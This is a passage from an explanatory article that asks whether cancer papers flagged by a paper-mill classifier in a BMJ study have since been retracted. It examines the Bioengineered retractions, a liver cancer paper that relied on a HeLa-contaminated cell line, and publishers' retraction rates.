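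Elsevier bears a larger share of the blame because it chose to run the journal at such a large scale. The journal published more than 10,000 articles in 2024. By September 2026, after the delisting, it had published fewer than 1,000 that year.

COPE gives the editor the final decision on a retraction and the publisher a supporting role, so that commercial interests don't decide what stays in print. It makes an exception when the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. That exception matters at journals such as *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, another Elsevier title, which retracted 13 papers in October 2026, including four by a former editor-in-chief (Retraction Watch, *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC*, 2026).

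The rule also causes problems with the flagged papers, even when every editor is honest. If each editor at a large publisher decides alone, authors who bought papers from the same mill could get different results. The publisher has to assemble the evidence from all its journals, but it also earns money from those journals and may want to limit the damage.

One possible compromise is for a publisher with many flagged cancer papers to appoint a cancer biologist who has access to the review records of all its journals and no stake in any of them. Retraction Watch's *Ceramics journal pulls dozens of papers flagged for integrity concerns* (2026) reports a similar arrangement at *Ceramics International*, where an independent expert in the field requested more than 50 of the 56 retractions in 2026.

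## Have flagged cancer papers been retracted since?

Journals retracted many cancer papers in 2026, and the classifier had probably flagged a good number of them. But there is no evidence that a flag led to any of the retractions described below. The best-documented retractions are from *Bioengineered*, a Taylor & Francis journal whose troubles began in 2021, long before Scancar and colleagues built their classifier.

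### What would show that a flag led to a retraction

Even if a journal retracted a flagged cancer paper after the study came out in January 2026, the classifier's flag may have played no part in the journal's decision.

An overlap between flags and retractions is little evidence that the flags led to the retractions, because the classifier was trained on retracted papers. In the internal test, it flagged 239 of 276 papers that journals had already retracted as paper-mill products, so the flags can't have caused those retractions. If it does equally well on mill papers that journals retract later, it will have flagged about 87% of them, whatever made the journals investigate. Even if journals retracted cancer papers at random, the classifier would have flagged about one in ten of the retracted papers.

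The timing of a retraction is also weak evidence that the flagging led to it, since a retraction in 2026 often follows an investigation that began years earlier. Some papers retracted in 2026 can't be among the 261,245 flagged, because the study covered papers only through 2024 and excluded reviews and clinical trials.

Attributing a retraction to a flag would require evidence that the publisher had obtained the list from Barnett, examined the paper because it was on the list, and then found grounds to retract it. Retraction notices rarely include these details. Several of the *Bioengineered* notices contain the phrase "internal integrity audits revealed concerns", but no explanation of why the journal audited those papers. The flags may therefore have played a part even when a notice doesn't mention the classifier.

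As long as the list is private, outsiders usually can't check whether the classifier flagged a particular retracted paper. If they had the list, they could compare retraction rates for flagged papers and similar unflagged ones at the same publisher. Suppose that before a publisher received the list, it retracted two of every 1,000 flagged papers and one of every 1,000 unflagged ones each year. If the rate for flagged papers then rose to ten while the rate for unflagged papers stayed at one, that would be good evidence that the list led to more retractions, especially if publishers without the list showed no such change.

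Barnett's team could partly answer the question without naming any papers, by saying which publishers have asked for the list and how many of the cancer papers retracted in 2026 are on it.

It is also early to expect results. *The BMJ* published the study just over ten months ago, and journals often take longer than that to investigate a paper after someone reports a specific problem. The lack of a known case doesn't show that publishers have ignored the flags.

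### The *Bioengineered* retractions

In 2021, the biotechnology journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a sudden rise in submissions and in requests to change author lists after submission. Both can be signs of a paper mill. Taylor & Francis's *Publisher note* (2025) concedes that the journal's editorial integrity was compromised between 2021 and 2022, and says a paper mill may have targeted it.

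Clarivate put the journal on hold in 2024 and removed it from Web of Science, its citation index, in the spring of 2025. By then the journal had retracted 86 papers since January 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup*. Sleuths were asking why it had not retracted hundreds of others with possibly manipulated images. The journal faced an embargo of up to two years before it could return to the index. Removal hurts a journal because Clarivate gives impact factors only to journals it indexes, and many authors need to publish in a journal that has one.

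Some of the pressure came from René Aquarius, the Dutch sleuth who also posted the duplicated western blots. In a March 2025 preprint, he reported signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of some 900 papers that the journal had published between 2010 and 2023, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

On 2 July 2025, Taylor & Francis stopped accepting new manuscripts for the journal so that its staff and the journal's editors could concentrate on the investigations. It also put an "under investigation" notice on more than 1,000 published articles. Scancar and his co-authors posted their preprint two months later, so the classifier can't be the reason the journal was under investigation.

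The journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). At least four of them, all with notices dated 1 October, concern cancer. The real number is probably higher, because these four come from a handful of notices rather than a full count.

One of the four papers claimed that a circular RNA (an RNA molecule whose ends join to form a loop) promotes lung cancer through a microRNA and a protein. *Bioengineered*'s *Statement of Retraction* (2026) for this paper cites several changes of authorship between submission and acceptance, and discrepancies in the ethics statements. The authors did not reply when the journal asked for an explanation. *Bioengineered* also retracted a gastric cancer paper over authorship changes that its authors could not explain satisfactorily, and a thyroid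 cancer paper whose authors did not respond to similar questions. It retracted the fourth, a breast cancer paper, over concerns about the data, and its authors did not reply either.

The retractions continued on 5 November with papers on cervical, breast and ovarian cancer, all over doubts about the data. Only the ovarian cancer team supplied its original data. The journal decided that the data and the team's answers did not sufficiently address the concerns. The retraction notice gives no details of the problems, so readers can't tell from it whether the team invented an experiment or made a serious mistake.

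None of these notices mentions the classifier or says that a paper mill wrote the paper. But the authorship changes are what one would expect if someone had sold authorship, and only the publisher could find them, because readers see only the final author list. Searching titles and abstracts would not have revealed this evidence, and neither would Aquarius's search for copied images.

The investigation also covers research unrelated to cancer. On 19 January 2026, ten days before *The BMJ* published the study, *Bioengineered* retracted a special issue from a conference on waste treatment. In November, it retracted a paper about biofilms, the layers of microbes that form on surfaces, for the same kind of authorship changes as in the lung cancer paper. A journal checking a list of flagged cancer papers would have had no reason to look at either.

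The October batch is less than 12% of the articles that received an "under investigation" notice. The journal has retracted others before and since, and may have cleared some. Still, the pace is slow for a publisher that has closed the journal to new work, holds the submission records and has known about the problem since 2021. A publisher starting with only a list of flagged papers would be much further behind.

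### A liver cancer study that used cervical cancer cells

At the end of November, Retraction Watch reported that a Springer Nature journal had retracted a liver cancer paper with nearly 200 citations. Jennifer Byrne, who co-wrote the BMJ study, noticed at once that the researchers had relied mainly on a cell line called SMMC-7721. Laboratories have used it as a model of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common form of liver cancer. "But it's actually a cervical cancer cell line", she said, explaining that HeLa cells had contaminated it.

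HeLa cells come from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour and grow so fast that they can take over another culture. Biologists have known for decades that HeLa cells contaminate many cell lines. If researchers block a gene in SMMC-7721 cells and the cells grow more slowly, they have learned something about cervical cancer. Their conclusion about liver cancer has no support, even if they ran every experiment honestly and reported it accurately.

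The cell line does not appear to have been the journal's main reason for the retraction. Byrne was commenting on a paper the journal had already retracted, so her link to the BMJ study is not evidence that a flag prompted the decision. Whether the classifier flagged the paper is not public.

The case shows a limit of any check based on titles and abstracts. An abstract may refer only to "liver cancer cells", with the cell line named in the methods section. Even if the abstract names SMMC-7721, the classifier has no list of faulty cell lines to check it against. It might have learned that the name is common in retracted mill papers, but that association wouldn't identify what kind of cells they are.

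The classifier did not flag 243 of the 873 papers with reported cell-line or sequence errors, so a publisher that examined only its flagged papers would miss many with such errors. It could find them more directly by searching its full texts for the names of known faulty cell lines. The search would take little time, but an expert would still have to decide how much each paper's conclusions depend on the cells.

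A search like this would also turn up papers by honest scientists who bought or borrowed mislabeled cells. Readers need a warning about those papers as much as about fakes, but those scientists don't deserve the same suspicion.

### Other large batches in 2026

Elsevier retracted 136 papers from *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy* in 2026 after reviewing the journal, which paper mills had targeted before. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (7 December 2026) reported that 71 of the retraction notices cite problems with images and 48 with references. Several notices also describe irregularities that could indicate systematic manipulation, although it is unclear whether the papers are connected.

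Elsevier says its review found concerns about images, authorship changes and citations. The classifier does not analyze any of these. Elsevier may have used the classifier's flags to choose which papers to examine first, but nothing in its statement suggests that it did.

Another Elsevier title, the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*, retracted more than 100 special-issue papers for manipulated peer review, including some on cancer. Most were published in 2024 and 2025. The journal published nearly 5,000 articles in 2023 and more than 10,300 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch. The 2025 papers are too recent for the BMJ study to have screened, so its flags could not have led anyone to them.

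The batches at these two journals and the October batch at *Bioengineered* total fewer than 400 papers. Even if all of them were cancer papers that the classifier had flagged, they would make up less than 0.2% of the 261,245 flagged papers. The liver cancer case shows that there were other cancer retractions that year, but only very large batches would change that percentage much.

At the end of October, Retraction Watch said its database held more than 68,000 retractions, covering every field of research and every reason for retraction. The 250,000 flagged cancer papers are almost four times as many. Tens of thousands of the flags are probably wrong, but even if only 153,000 are right, that is still more than twice the number of retractions in the database.

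The year's largest batch of retractions came from IEEE, the engineering society, and was unrelated to cancer. IEEE retracted about 1,400 papers in October after finding that they broke its publication principles, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*. A rise in retractions across all fields in 2026 would therefore be very weak evidence that the cancer study had an effect.

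### Do low retraction rates mean that a publisher is careless?

In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions at ten publishers. These were the nine with the most entries in the Retraction Watch Database, which he downloaded on 14 February 2026, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He divided the number of research papers each publisher had retracted by the number it had published since 1997, using a separate database, Dimensions.

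| Publisher | Retractions | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Papers reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 86 |
| Sage | 1,217 | 5.46 | 0 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Wiley (without Hindawi) | 3,817 | 6.21 | 0 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 10 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 2 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.70 | 0 |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 0 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.77 | 0 |
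| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 0 |

Elsevier has the lowest rate, although four of the others have retracted fewer than 2,000 papers each. It also accounts for 86 of the 98 cases in which a publisher reinstated a paper it had retracted. The large batches of 2026 came too late for the analysis, apart from any notices published before mid-February. Adding about 420 retractions for the two Elsevier journals described above and *Science of the Total Environment*, where Retraction Watch counted 165, would raise Elsevier's rate only to about 4.2, which would still be the lowest.

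A retraction rate combines two things that outsiders can't easily separate:

retraction rate = share of papers that deserve retraction × share of those papers that the publisher retracts

Ignoring papers retracted by mistake, a publisher retracts 4 of every 10,000 papers if 0.5% of its papers deserve retraction and it retracts 8% of those. Another publisher would have the same rate if 2% of its papers deserved retraction and it retracted 2% of those, even though it published four times as many bad papers for its size and retracted a much smaller share of them.

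In Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most new analysis finds* (2026), Oppenlaender similarly says that retraction rates reflect "different editorial cultures and detection strategies" as well as different levels of misconduct. Elsevier's low rate is therefore a reason to ask how the publisher looks for bad papers, but it doesn't prove neglect.

The BMJ study flagged about 40,000 cancer papers from each of Elsevier and Springer Nature, around 10% of each publisher's cancer research. Springer Nature's overall retraction rate is more than twice Elsevier's, but this doesn't show that it is much quicker to act against paper mills, because the two publishers' rates of retractions tagged "paper mill" are almost the same. Springer Nature has 191 such retractions and Elsevier has 322, or about 0.24 and 0.21 per 10,000 papers published.

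Much of Springer Nature's higher total comes from compromised peer review, which accounts for 36% of its retractions. Some of those papers may well have come from mills despite lacking the tag, but the overall rates can't be used to rank how well publishers deal with mills. Even if all the tagged papers were about cancer, Elsevier's 322 and Springer Nature's 191 would each equal less than 1% of that publisher's flags.

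Some of the rates also depend heavily on how publishers are grouped. Oppenlaender counts Hindawi separately from its owner, Wiley. Together, they would have a rate of about 24 per 10,000, nearly four times Wiley's figure in the table. That high rate would reflect both Wiley's purchase of a publisher with many bad papers and a serious effort to remove them.

The retraction rate for IOS Press, 284 per 10,000, is even less reliable. Oppenlaender's total for the publisher includes only 4,032 journal articles in all subjects, and the rest are book chapters. But the classifier flagged 3,079 cancer papers from IOS Press, 30% of its cancer papers, which implies that it published about 10,000 on cancer alone. The database must be missing most of its journals. Sage bought IOS Press in 2023, so Dimensions may now list those journals under Sage. The 1,671 retractions are real, though, and they show that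 a publisher with a high share of flagged papers has acted against many suspect papers.

Retraction speed is also a doubtful measure of diligence. IEEE typically retracted papers 41 days after publication, while PLOS took more than four years on average. But 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions are tagged as having notices with little or no information. PLOS may take longer partly because it goes back to old papers, as somebody would have to do with most of the flagged cancer papers.

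Elsevier's reinstatements are rare, at 1.3% of its retractions, and hard to interpret without reading the cases. A publisher might restore a paper because it retracted the paper too hastily, or because it was willing to admit an error when the authors appealed. Reversing mistaken retractions matters to honest authors whose papers have been flagged, and a publisher with no reinstatements may still have retracted papers by mistake.

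A better measure would start with papers that somebody has already questioned. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) does this for a field that includes microRNAs, a favourite subject of paper mills. It compares journals' retractions with readers' comments on their papers, and finds that many journals fall below the field's average. It interprets this as a sign that journals differ in how actively they respond to concerns, as well as in how many bad papers they receive.

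This ratio has its own weakness, because sleuths don't search every journal equally. A journal that retracted 40 papers after 200 well-founded comments would look worse than one that retracted one paper after two comments, even if the second journal had hundreds of fakes that nobody had examined. The flagged list could help, since the classifier screened all the journals the same way. Investigators could randomly sample the same number of flagged papers from each publisher, report the problems they found, and count how many the publisher had resolved a year later.
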